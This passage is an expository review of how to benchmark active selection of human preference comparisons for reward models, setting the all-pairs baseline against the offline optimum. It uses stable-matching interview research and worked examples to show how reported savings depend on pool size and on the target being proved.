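# Benchmarking the choice of human comparisons for reward models: the offline optimum and the all-pairs baseline

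## Reward models, comparisons and the two yardsticks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. It learns from comparisons in which a person reads a prompt with two responses and says which is better. Chatbot developers then use the scores to train the language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judgement costs money, so researchers have devised methods for choosing which comparisons to buy, and they usually report how much a method saves. The apparent saving depends a good deal on the baseline, which could be the cost of comparing every response with every other or the smallest number of comparisons that could have proved the result.

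### From comparisons to scores

Asking for comparisons is partly a matter of convenience. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. But a comparison yields only a winner, and training needs a number. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

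P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 2, A's chance of winning the comparison is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore show the differences between rewards but not their absolute level, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

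The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how a reward model is fitted. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. The loss for each label, meaning one recorded answer to a comparison, is minus the logarithm of the probability of that answer under the current scores. In the example, a label in favour of A has a loss of 0.31 and a label in favour of B a loss of 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so each label shifts the two scores towards the person's choice, and the less probable that choice was under the current scores, the larger the shift. Developers train the model because it reads the text of the responses and can therefore also score responses that nobody has compared.

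### What labels cost, and what active selection tries to save

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, and that the reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses, so there were 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

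Prices vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair for a later project with fewer than 20 trained annotators. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, the team annotated 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, and the project lasted roughly nine months. Time may have limited that project more than money did. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a higher price of $1.30 to $1.55 per human sample by dividing what an older data-collection project paid crowdworkers by the number of samples it produced. This figure is rough because it is a replication estimate that covers only labour.

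They compared the human data with preference data from a pipeline in which one language model writes the conversations and another judges the responses, at one to two cents per sample. At every budget up to $1,000, the machine-made data did as well as the human data or better. On general helpfulness, human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained. The case for buying human comparisons carefully is therefore strong but also a little precarious, because on their helpfulness task human data costs about 130 times as much as machine-made data. A method that cut the number of human labels tenfold would still leave the human data about 13 times as expensive.

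Active selection uses the answers so far to choose the next comparisons. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe the usual loop. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs and a reward model fitted to a few labels. A scoring rule rates candidate batches from the pool, annotators label the best-rated batch, and the developers retrain the model on all the labels so far. The loop repeats until the money runs out.

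The scoring rule can be based on Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows down a model's unknown parameters. For a reward model that is linear in its features, the information from a pair has two factors. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. It peaks at 0.25 for an even split and falls to about 0.01 when 99 people in 100 would agree, so a comparison with a predictable result adds almost no information. The second grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The two factors tend to conflict, because nearly identical responses split opinion evenly but differ little in their features. Shen and colleagues conclude that good comparisons cover varied features and have moderate differences in reward.

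### All pairs, or the shortest proof

The all-pairs baseline is the number of labels needed to compare every possible pair of responses once. For n responses to one prompt, this is n(n − 1)/2, or 6 labels for four responses and 4,950 for a hundred. At $1.30 per label, a hundred responses would cost $6,435 for a single prompt, so nearly any method looks inexpensive next to this baseline.

To illustrate the other yardstick, suppose one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst and answers every question accordingly. Three comparisons establish the full ranking: A with B, B with C, and C with D. The winners of the other three pairs follow from these, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

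All three comparisons between neighbours are needed to prove the order A, B, C, D. Without B against C, the answers to all five other comparisons would fit A, C, B, D just as well, because swapping two neighbours changes only the comparison between them. The same is true of any pair of neighbours in a ranking of any length, so proving a ranking of n responses takes exactly the n − 1 comparisons between neighbours.

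A set of queries like this is a certificate, meaning that its answers prove the result to someone who knew nothing beforehand. Diwan, Hellerstein and Megow (2025), in *Optimal Verification of a Minimum-Weight Basis in an Uncertainty Matroid*, formally define certificates for a family of problems that includes finding the cheapest network to connect a set of points when the price of each link is uncertain. Adapted to preferences, the definition is that a set of comparisons is a certificate for a result if the result holds under every set of preferences that agrees with the answers. The offline optimum is the size of the smallest certificate, which can be computed using full knowledge of the true preferences.

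The offline optimum counts the questions needed to prove the ranking to an auditor who sees only the annotator's answers. The person computing it already knows the ranking and can use it to pick the right questions, but must still ask them. Diwan and colleagues build the same rule into their problem, where the solver knows every value but must still query a value in order to "use" it. Without this rule, the optimum would be zero for every problem and useless as a yardstick.

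A questioner without that knowledge will usually ask more. They might begin by comparing A with D, get a true answer, and find later that they didn't need it. The competitive ratio measures this excess as a strategy's query count divided by the offline optimum, in the worst case over all instances. For a ranking of 100 responses, the offline optimum is 99 comparisons. There are 100 factorial possible orders, and each answer can at best halve the number remaining, so any strategy needs at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs more than 573. The best achievable ratio is therefore between 5.3 and 5.8, and it grows with the logarithm of n. A method that used 600 comparisons would use 88% fewer than all pairs but about six times the offline optimum, which is close to the best that any method could guarantee.

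The gap in difficulty between finding an answer and proving it correct can be much larger than that. In the network problem, Diwan and colleagues report a best possible ratio of 2 when the uncertain prices lie strictly inside known ranges. If a price can equal an endpoint of its range, the ratio grows with the size of the problem. The ratio drops back to 2 when the strategy is given a correct network and only has to prove it correct, so the whole increase comes from having to find the network.

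The offline optimum was a yardstick before preference research used it. Goswami and Jacob (2023), in *An Algorithm for Bichromatic Sorting with Polylog Competitive Ratio*, trace the comparison with the cheapest proof to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2000 on queries with different prices. Some researchers call finding this proof the "verification" problem and others call it the "offline" problem, as *Query Minimization under Stochastic Uncertainty* (2020) notes. For experiments, *Query-Competitive Sorting with Uncertainty* (2020) recommends computing the offline solution to evaluate algorithms that must work without it.

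Rastegari, Goldberg and Manlove (2016) argued in *Preference Elicitation in Matching Markets via Interviews* that a strategy for arranging interviews, for instance between hospitals and junior doctors, should be compared with the fewest interviews that would suffice for someone who already knew every preference, rather than with holding every possible interview. It is much less clear whether this argument applies to reward modelling, because people's answers are noisy and their preferences may shift.

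### The other meaning of "offline"

Writing about language models usually uses "offline" in a different sense, to mean that developers collect all the labels before any training. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as offline when developers collect the preference data once, from models that do not change in the meantime, and train the reward model on that fixed dataset. Nobody in this setting knows the true preferences in advance.

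No strategy that proves its result can beat an offline optimum, whereas offline training is a baseline that new methods are meant to beat. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses offline RLHF as such a baseline. Its method updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline RLHF with 200,000. A reader who took "offline" to mean the offline optimum would think "ten times better than offline" was impossible. The labels came from a simulator, itself a reward model trained on real human feedback, and the choice of comparisons was only one of several changes behind the gain.

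### Each target has its own optimum

So far the target, meaning what the answers must determine, has been a full ranking. It could also be the best response alone or the winner of every pair in the pool, and the yardstick changes with the target.

Proving that A is the best of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, since each of the others must lose at least once. Proving the full ranking takes the same number, but *Sorting and Selection with Random Costs* (2007) explains that only one smallest set of comparisons proves a ranking, whereas a proof of the maximum can use any set that links the best item to each of the others by a chain of wins. With four responses, six different sets of three comparisons prove that A is best, and only one of them also proves the ranking.

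The more important difference is in the search. To find the best of 100 responses, an annotator can compare the first two, compare the winner with the third, and so on. This takes 99 comparisons and no prior knowledge. The same comparisons prove that the final winner is the best, so the competitive ratio is exactly 1, compared with above 5 for the ranking. A method that looks mediocre against the optimum for one target may therefore be as good as possible for another.

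Comparisons differ in cost if some take ten seconds and others five minutes. *On Instance-Optimal Algorithms for a Generalization of Nuts and Bolts* (2022) treats a case with unequal costs in which sorting has a better competitive ratio than finding the maximum, although sorting can never cost less. This happens because the cheapest proof of a ranking also costs more than the cheapest proof of a maximum, so the sorting algorithm's cost is divided by a larger number. Competitive ratios for different targets therefore can't be compared directly.

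In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) adopt the third target, the winner of every pair, for reward models. They object to judging a reward model by its top pick, because a model may correctly identify the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order. That error is tolerable in a system that generates several responses and shows the user only the highest-scoring one, but it matters more when training a language model, which produces many middling responses and learns from their order.

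When all the pairs come from one pool of responses to one prompt, and preferences are consistent, deciding every pair amounts to ranking the responses. Zhao and Jun's pool instead has many prompts with two responses each. If nothing connects the prompts, no answer implies any other. The smallest certificate is then the entire pool, so the offline optimum equals the all-pairs baseline and active selection can't reduce the number of comparisons. Zhao and Jun save comparisons by assuming that one set of parameters governs all the preferences, so an answer about one prompt gives information about the others.

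## How stable matching measures interview strategies

Zhao and Jun have to assume that comparisons are linked, but in a job market the preferences already are. Whether a hospital can hire its favourite junior doctor depends on where that doctor would rather work, so many of the hospital's preferences never affect the outcome and nobody needs to ask about them. Rastegari and colleagues defined their offline optimum for markets of this kind, and a reader can calculate it by hand when the market is small.

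### Stable matchings and what interviews reveal

Suppose several hospitals each have one post for a resident (a junior doctor). A matching gives each resident at most one hospital and each hospital at most one resident. A resident and a hospital block the matching if they both prefer each other to the partners they got. A matching is stable if no pair blocks it.

Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists, and their procedure for finding one is called deferred acceptance. Each unplaced resident applies to their favourite among the hospitals that haven't yet rejected them. A hospital with more than one applicant provisionally keeps the one it likes best and rejects the rest. When applications stop, the provisional places become final. This gives every resident the best hospital they could have in any stable matching. If the hospitals make the offers instead, every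 hospital gets its best possible resident, and the two matchings can differ.

The procedure assumes that everyone can rank everyone on the other side, which is unrealistic in a large market. *Two-Sided Matching with Partial Information* (Rastegari, Condon and colleagues, 2013) notes that American medical students typically interview at 10 to 15 of about a thousand hospitals. *Preference Elicitation and Interview Minimization in Stable Matchings* (Drummond and Boutilier, 2014) cites a cost of $1,000 to $5,000 per resident for an average of 11 interviews.

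The 2013 paper introduced the model of interviews that the later work uses. Each participant starts with a partial order, which ranks some candidates against each other and leaves other pairs uncompared. For example, a hospital may sort residents into tiers without yet knowing the order within each tier. Each interview is between one resident and one hospital, and both learn from it. A participant who has interviewed several candidates knows their true order. One interview reveals no comparisons, but interviewing nine candidates reveals all 36 comparisons among them, just as ranking nine responses did for InstructGPT.

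A matching can often be shown to be stable before all the preferences are known. Rastegari and colleagues aim for a super-stable matching, which is stable whatever the unknown preferences turn out to be. This requires that, for every resident and hospital that are not matched to each other, at least one of the two already knows that it prefers its own partner to being matched with the other. A set of interviews that establishes this is a certificate for the matching. A market may have no super-stable matching at the outset, but it always has one once every interview has taken place.

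### Why not compare with every interview?

Rastegari and colleagues describe a market with four residents and four hospitals, in which everyone agrees that two of the residents and two of the hospitals are top-tier. Whatever the preferences within the tiers, a stable matching must place top-tier residents in top-tier hospitals, so the 8 of 16 possible interviews that cross tiers are useless. A strategy that skips them needs half as many interviews as the "conduct all interviews" baseline and uses only what everyone knew beforehand.

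They argue for the offline optimum as a benchmark by analogy with online algorithms, which have to act before all the information is available. Here, the offline optimum is the fewest interviews that make some matching super-stable.

The difference between the two yardsticks is easier to see in a larger market. Suppose 100 residents and 100 hospitals fall into ten agreed tiers, with ten of each per tier, and every resident interviews with every hospital in the same tier. That makes 1,000 interviews, 90% fewer than the 10,000 possible. The offline optimum, however, is at least 990. If a resident and a hospital in the same tier aren't matched to each other, one of them must know that they prefer their own partner, which requires having interviewed both the partner and the other candidate. All 90 such pairs in a tier must therefore meet. At most one of the tier's ten matched pairs can skip its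 interview. If two did, neither the resident from one pair nor the hospital from the other could know that they preferred their own partner. Each tier therefore needs at least 99 of its 100 interviews.

So the strategy is within about 1% of the optimum, although it doesn't use any of the answers. The tiers account for the entire 90%, and an adaptive strategy could save at most ten more interviews. I think this is the best reason to prefer the offline optimum, but the example also shows that a simple strategy can score well on it.

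### A market where four interviews replace three

The offline optimum is usually out of reach for a strategy that starts without the preferences. Rastegari and colleagues show this with two residents, r1 and r2, and two hospitals, h1 and h2, where nobody has any initial information. The true preferences are:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | h1 | h2 |
| r2 | h2 | h1 |
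| h1 | r2 | r1 |
| h2 | r2 | r1 |

Since r2 and h2 are each other's first choice, any stable matching must pair them, which leaves r1 with h1. Three interviews prove this: r2 with h2, r2 with h1, and r1 with h2. After these, r2 knows that h2 is the better hospital, and h2 knows that r2 is the better resident. Neither will leave the other, so r1 and h1 don't need to interview, whatever they think of each other.

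At the start, an online strategy has no way to distinguish the four interviews, so whichever one it picks first, the names can be arranged to make that interview unnecessary. The strategy then needs the other three as well, for a total of 4 against an optimum of 3. No deterministic strategy can therefore guarantee a competitive ratio below 4/3, even in a market this small. The optimum is three interviews in the 14 of 16 possible preference combinations where a resident and a hospital are each other's first choice, and four in the other two.

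The gap widens if the target is the best stable matching for the hospitals. In an example from Rastegari, Condon and colleagues, retold here with hospitals as the employers, everyone knows that resident r1 prefers hospital h1 and r2 prefers h2, but the hospitals don't know their own preferences. Giving both residents their first choice is also best for the hospitals unless h1 prefers r2 and h2 prefers r1. Two interviews are enough to rule that out if they show that one hospital prefers the resident who prefers it. If this is true only of h1, a strategy that starts with h1 needs two interviews, but one that starts with h2 needs four. Rastegari, Condon and colleagues conclude that in some markets no strategy uses the fewest possible interviews for every set of preferences. Minimising the expected number is always possible in principle, but the best strategy then depends on how likely each set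 of preferences is.

### Why the optimum is hard to compute

Rastegari and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest set of interviews is NP-hard even when every preference is known, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from vertex cover, a standard hard problem in which the task is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end.

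The proof turns a network into a matching market. Each point i becomes a resident ri and a hospital hi, who are each other's first choice but don't know it yet. Each line between points i and j adds one extra possible pair, ri with hj, and no other pairs are considered. The only stable matching puts every ri with hi, and a certificate has to rule out each of the extra pairs.

Ruling out the pair ri and hj requires an interview between them. One of them must also interview their own partner, hi for ri or rj for hj, to compare the two. Each line therefore needs its own interview, plus an interview between partners at at least one of its ends. The points where partners interview each other form a vertex cover. A cover of K points corresponds to K interviews plus one for each line, so finding the fewest interviews means finding the smallest cover.

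A triangle shows how this works. It has three points and three lines, so there are six possible interviews:

- between partners: r1–h1, r2–h2 and r3–h3
- along the lines: r1–h2, r2–h3 and r3–h1

The three interviews along the lines are required. If we add r1–h1, r1 learns that h1 is better than h2, and h1 learns that r1 is better than r3, which rules out two of the three extra pairs. But r2 and h3 have met only each other, so neither can make a comparison. Adding r2–h2 rules out the third pair, for a total of 5 interviews out of 6. Four interviews are not enough, because one added interview can rule out at most two of the extra pairs.

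A star with one centre and three arms also has three lines, but they all meet at the centre, so it needs only 4 of the 7 possible interviews. Compared with holding every interview, a strategy can therefore save at most 17% in the triangle and 43% in the star. A percentage saving means little unless the reader knows which market it came from.

The problem is easier in some markets when the target is one specified stable matching. Every pair that might block the matching must interview. If one of the two would really like to switch, the other must be the one to refuse, and so must interview their own partner. There is a choice to make only when both would refuse, and vertex cover comes in only through these choices. Rastegari and colleagues identify three cases that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve:

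- One side already knows its full preferences, for instance because all the hospitals rank residents by the same exam results. There are then no choices left, and the optimum is a simple count.
- Nobody has more than two candidates in any tier. The network then breaks up into paths and cycles, whose smallest covers are easy to find.
- Everyone on each side agrees on the tiers, as students might when they use the same university league tables. The network then breaks up into clusters in which every point is joined to every other, and a cluster of ten points needs nine.

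If any stable matching is acceptable, one can solve the problem for each stable matching and take the smallest answer, which is practical when there are few stable matchings. It was an open question in the 2016 paper whether some restricted version of the general problem could be solved faster.

In other markets, an approximation may be good enough for a benchmark. A well-known method for vertex cover repeatedly picks a line with neither end chosen and takes both ends, which gives a cover at most twice the smallest size. For a specified matching, the total number of interviews is at most 1.5 times the optimum, because each line also adds at least one interview that is compulsory whichever ends are chosen.

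### Comparisons instead of interviews

Rastegari and colleagues left the online problem for future work and suggested studying it with comparison queries. Bampis, Dogeas and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Competitive Query Minimization for Stable Matching with One-Sided Uncertainty*, for markets where one side's preferences are known. Suppose the residents' preferences are known. In each comparison query, a hospital then answers which of two residents it prefers, the same kind of question annotators answer for a reward model.

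Bampis and colleagues prove that deferred acceptance, with the residents applying, is 1-competitive for finding a stable matching, meaning that it never makes more comparisons than the offline optimum. A hospital compares two residents only when it already has a provisional resident and another one applies. It then rejects one of the two, so the number of comparisons equals the number of rejections.

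No certificate can use fewer comparisons than deferred acceptance. If a resident ends up with their fifth choice, the certificate must show that each of the four hospitals they liked better prefers its own resident, so this resident must lose at least one comparison at each of the four. Across the whole market, a certificate therefore needs at least one comparison for every place that a resident falls below their first choice. Deferred acceptance gives each resident the best hospital they can get in any stable matching, which minimizes the total number of places, and it uses exactly one comparison for each place. Each hospital in effect searches for its best applicant by keeping the winner so far, so the same argument explains the competitive ratio of 1 for finding the best of n responses.

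A strategy can have a low competitive ratio and still ask many questions. If 100 residents all rank 100 hospitals in the same order, one resident gets their first choice, one their second, and so on down to the hundredth. That takes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 comparisons, which is also the offline optimum. Bampis and colleagues point out that the instances that force a strategy to ask the most questions can be "easy" for the competitive ratio, because the optimum is large too. The instances that separate good strategies from bad ones have a short proof that is hard to find.

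Such instances arise once the target is the best stable matching for the hospitals. The example with two hospitals extends to a ring of n. Each resident has a different hospital as their first choice, would accept the next one round the ring, and considers no others. Giving all the residents their first choice is stable. The only alternative moves every resident on by one place, and it is stable only if every hospital prefers its new resident to its old one. If exactly one hospital prefers its old resident, a single comparison there proves that the first matching is also the best for the hospitals. A strategy that isn't told which hospital this is may need comparisons at all n, and checking the hospitals in random order still takes (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average.

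Bampis and colleagues show that a ratio of order n is the best possible for this target. In a ring of 100 hospitals, a strategy could use 100 times as many interviews as the optimum without being flawed.

The offline problem is also NP-hard for the hospitals' best matching. Bampis and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a factor of order log n · log log n of the optimum. This guarantee weakens as the market grows, so a strategy's true ratio could be quite uncertain in a large market. The earlier hardness proof by Rastegari, Condon and colleagues uses the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no closed loop remains. One answer can break the single loop in the ring, but a large market can have many overlapping loops.

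A third task is to verify that a proposed matching is stable. When neither side's preferences are known, Bampis and colleagues give a strategy that uses at most twice the optimal number of comparisons. For each resident and hospital not matched to each other, it is enough to ask one whether they prefer their own partner and, if they don't, to ask the other. Any proof of stability needs at least one comparison for each such pair, and this strategy uses at most two.

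They drop the ratio if the proposed matching is unstable. When the residents' preferences are known, one answer can reveal a blocking pair, so the optimum is 1. In the market where all 100 residents have the same ranking, 4,950 pairs might block, and a strategy may have to check all of them to find the only one that does. Every strategy has a very poor ratio here, so the ratio can't distinguish between them.

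### Two interviews each, with a weaker guarantee

Other researchers have asked how many interviews a market needs on average. In *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching*, Babaioff, Gil and Romm (2026) assume that the value of each possible match is drawn from a probability distribution. In their main setting, before any interviews, applicants expect the same value from every position, and positions expect the same value from every applicant. An interview reveals the actual values to both parties, and each has an even chance of finding the match better than expected.

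With n applicants and at least as many positions, the algorithm uses 2n interviews on average, plus a term that grows no faster than the cube of log n. That is about two per applicant in large markets, and in simulations the figure was already close to two in small ones. The algorithm is a version of deferred acceptance in which an applicant interviews at a position before applying to it. Most applicants stop at the first position that beats their expectations. Each interview has a 50% chance of finding one, so this takes two interviews on average. Towards the end, an applicant may lose a place to a rival and set off a chain of further rejections. Most of the proof shows that these chains add few interviews.

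The result looks much better than anything possible under super-stability because it uses a weaker condition, interim stability, which Ashlagi, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025). Every matched pair must have interviewed, and no other pair may want to leave the matching together given what they know so far. A resident and a hospital that haven't interviewed judge each other by expected value. In a market of 100 residents and 100 hospitals with no initial information, Babaioff and colleagues need only about 200 interviews, while the argument used for the tiers gives an offline optimum under super-stability of at least 9,999 of the 10,000 possible interviews.

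A matching can therefore be interim stable even though many pairs would leave together if they met. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant who stops at the first above-average position would, on average, prefer about a quarter of the other positions. The employer had no such choice and would, on average, prefer about half of the other applicants. Roughly one pair in eight would then block the matching if everyone knew their true preferences. This may be acceptable in a job market, where people act on what they know, but interim stability is a different goal from stability under true preferences, so the two interview counts aren't directly comparable.

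Babaioff and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that always guarantees interim stability must sometimes use more than 2n − 2 interviews. Otherwise, there is a chance that some applicant and some position have each had a single, disappointing interview with someone else, and would both prefer to interview with each other. Like the offline optimum, this lower bound is a benchmark for their average number of interviews, but it applies to the whole class of markets and doesn't show how many interviews a particular market needs.

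The average also depends on assumptions about preferences. If all applicants are equivalent to the positions but not vice versa, the guarantee becomes at most four interviews per position. Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether a constant number per person is enough in general. For markets where participants agree in advance on how to rank the other side, the result of Ashlagi and colleagues requires a number of interviews per person that grows with the square of log n. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) relaxes the target further, to matchings that become interim stable once a vanishingly small fraction of participants is removed.

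### Asking easy questions first

Drummond and Boutilier tested their method, Refine-then-Interview, experimentally. It begins with questions that people can answer without an interview, and uses interviews only for candidates who are close in the ranking. In most of their tests, a person could compare two candidates at least four places apart without an interview.

The low-effort question asks someone to split a group of candidates into a better half and a worse half, leaving aside those in the middle they can't place. After each round, the method looks for the matching with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how many places in the ranking a blocking pair could gain by leaving the matching, under the least favourable preferences that still fit the answers. The method then puts its next questions to the people responsible for that worst case. Once the regret reaches zero, the matching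 is super-stable.

The tests used 20 random markets for each setting. When people had very similar preferences, increasing the market from 124 to 252 participants per side raised the number of interviews only from 8.8 to 9.0 per person, while the number of splitting questions rose from 4.6 to 5.9. The number of interviews depended mainly on how far apart two candidates had to be for a person to compare them unaided.

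The experiment also compared Drummond and Boutilier's method with something close to an offline optimum. Rastegari, Condon and colleagues had found a special case in which one strategy uses the fewest interviews for every set of preferences, when everyone on one side starts with the same tiers and pairs must interview before they match. Drummond and Boutilier gave their own method the same starting information. With 252 participants per side, it used 8% more interviews per person than the older strategy when preferences were very similar (3.92 against 3.64) and 34% more when they were more varied (3.24 against 2.41). The comparison isn't exact, because the older strategy has to find the best matching for one side, while the new one can stop at any stable matching. The minimum number of interviews for this easier target may be lower, so these percentages may be too small.

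In return, the new method needed far fewer rounds, about 9 instead of 315 in the first case, so many interviews could take place at the same time. The number of interviews doesn't reflect this advantage or the work needed to get the starting information. Drummond and Boutilier estimate that sorting 252 candidates into the tiers that the older strategy needs would take 1,445 comparisons. An offline optimum that starts from known tiers doesn't count any of these comparisons.

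### What the matching benchmark assumes

The offline optimum in these papers assumes that answers are exact. After interviewing two candidates, a person ranks them correctly and never has to repeat the question. Babaioff and colleagues state that the value each side assigns to a match is fixed after the interview. Every count above relies on this assumption because it includes each required interview or comparison only once. If any answer could be wrong, no finite number of interviews would make a matching super-stable, since the answers would never completely rule out the other possible rankings. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead aims to find the right matching with high probability.

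The papers by Rastegari and her co-authors also assume that everyone has a fixed, strict ranking before the first interview. When two candidates are in the same tier, a person can't compare them yet but does rank one above the other. Interviews reveal this ranking without changing it. The offline algorithm depends on this assumption because it is given the rankings in advance.

Every interview counts equally, and only the total matters. Rastegari and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the total might give a few people most of the interviews and others hardly any, and they suggest studying fairer schedules.

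Finally, a polynomial-time algorithm can use the interview results to decide whether a super-stable matching exists and find one if it does. Interviewing can therefore stop once the algorithm finds one, even if some of the true preferences are still unknown.

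## Why savings against all pairs mislead

The matching results assume exact answers, which human annotators rarely give. We keep that assumption for now because the problem with the all-pairs baseline is unrelated to noise. Suppose one annotator answers every comparison correctly and has transitive preferences, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

### The same method on a larger pool

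Binary insertion is a textbook method for ranking by comparisons that adds one response at a time to a ranked list. It compares each new response with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one place is left. Adding the fifth response takes up to three comparisons, and adding the hundredth takes up to seven. Ranking ten responses takes at most 25 comparisons and ranking a hundred takes at most 573, the same maximums as merge sort.

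| Responses | All pairs | Binary insertion, at most | Online floor | Offline optimum | Saving against all pairs | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 44% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 525 | 99 | 88% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 8,530 | 999 | 98% | 9.0 |

The online floor is the fewest comparisons that could distinguish all possible orders. Any strategy that starts without knowing the ranking needs at least that many in the worst case. If all orders are equally likely, it also averages at least 21.8 comparisons for ten responses and 524.8 for a hundred.

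Every row of the table describes the same method. As the number of responses grows, its saving against all pairs rises from modest to very large, while its ratio to the offline optimum steadily worsens. Its distance from the online floor changes little, from 14% above the floor for ten responses to 9% for a hundred and 5% for a thousand.

Most of the saving comes from transitivity, which any sensible sorting method uses. If preferences could be cyclic, no comparison's result could be inferred from the others, and the offline optimum would be all 4,950 comparisons. So a saving of 88% mainly reflects the pool's size of about a hundred responses and the method's reliance on transitivity.

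Differences between methods also look small when expressed as percentage savings. For a hundred responses, merge-insertion sort never needs more than 534 comparisons, which removes most of binary insertion's excess over the floor. Yet the saving only rises from 88.4% to 89.2%, and no strategy can guarantee more than 89.4%. A method that used twice as many comparisons as binary insertion would still save 77%. With ten responses, no method can guarantee more than 51%, so even the best one looks worse than that wasteful method does with a hundred.

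### Savings in recent papers

Recent work often reports savings of this kind, and some of them follow from the number of items alone. *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a neural network makes about 1,400 times fewer comparisons among 20,000 face images when a search tree replaces exhaustive comparison. This figure is n² divided by n log₂ n, or 20,000 divided by 14.3, so it could have been calculated before running the network. With 40,000 images it would have been about 2,600. Counting each pair once instead of twice would halve both figures.

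*SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranks 150 candidates per query with a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs candidates that have similar scores so far. This cuts 11,175 comparisons to 1,500, a factor of about 7.5. But binary insertion would need at most 945, and the online floor is 873. The tournament's ranking also disagreed with the exhaustive one on 700 pairs, about 6%. The factor of 7.5 doesn't show whether the tournament's extra comparisons over binary insertion were worth making. They may have been if the verdicts were inconsistent, since one wrong verdict can make binary insertion place a candidate far from its correct position.

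A project can report a large saving even if it picks its comparisons at random. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studies the aesthetic quality of paintings, with 50 paintings and therefore 1,225 pairs per category. In a pilot with a vision-language model as the judge, scores from a random 612 of the pairs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from the full set, "at roughly half the annotation cost". The correlation is partly due to overlap, because the 612 judgements are also half of the reference data. Even so, an active method that reported a 50% saving on this task would only have matched random selection.

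Park, Chung and Jang (2025), in *EZ-Sort*, report their saving against a sorting method as well as against all pairs, and the two figures move in opposite directions. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to put pictures in a rough order. It then runs merge sort and sends only the uncertain comparisons to people. These are the numbers of human comparisons for ranking faces by age:

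| Images | All pairs | Earlier sorting method | EZ-Sort | Saving against all pairs | Saving against sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 126 | 89 | 79.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 240 | 142 | 88.4% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 582 | 467 | 90.6% | 19.8% |

When the pool grew from 50 to 100 images, the benefit of adding CLIP to a sorting method fell by half, which Park and colleagues attribute to greater uncertainty in CLIP's predictions. The saving against all pairs still rose because the pool was larger, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the method was working better.

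The same problem appears in work on reward models. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated noisy comparisons among 100 items with hidden true values. Their best method, a Swiss tournament that favours pairs with unpredictable results, estimated the values more accurately than methods that compare all 4,950 pairs, and they describe it as using "9 times less data". But they set nearly all the methods to use around 550 comparisons, so the standard approach of drawing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley-Terry model also used nine times less data. With 1,000 items and the same number of comparisons per item, the factor would have been 91.

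Their comparison at equal budgets is more useful. With about 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss tournaments consistently beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit. The ninefold figure is also a little uncertain, because they report only that the best method used "fewer than 2500 pairs" on average in a second experiment with the same number of items. If the average was close to 2,500, the factor would be about two.

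### When only the best response matters

The effect of pool size is even clearer when the goal is to find the best response. Comparing each new response with the winner so far always takes n − 1 comparisons for n responses, which matches the offline optimum. Its saving against all pairs is 1 − 2/n, so the saving rises from 80% for ten responses to 98% for a hundred, even though the method is optimal in both cases.

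The information floor is far too low when the target is the single best response. A hundred responses have a hundred possible winners, and seven comparisons can distinguish 128 cases, so the floor is 7, but the true minimum is 99. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it says that finding the best of N responses takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, "via a simple tournament procedure". That formula gives the number of rounds. A knockout tournament with eight responses has three rounds but seven matches, because seven responses have to lose. Counting three comparisons instead of seven inflates the saving against all 28 pairs from 75% to 89%.

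Both lower limits are valid, so the larger is the one to use. For a hundred responses, the larger limit is the online floor of 525 comparisons for producing the full ranking, and the offline optimum of 99 comparisons for identifying the best response.

### When rewards depend on a few features

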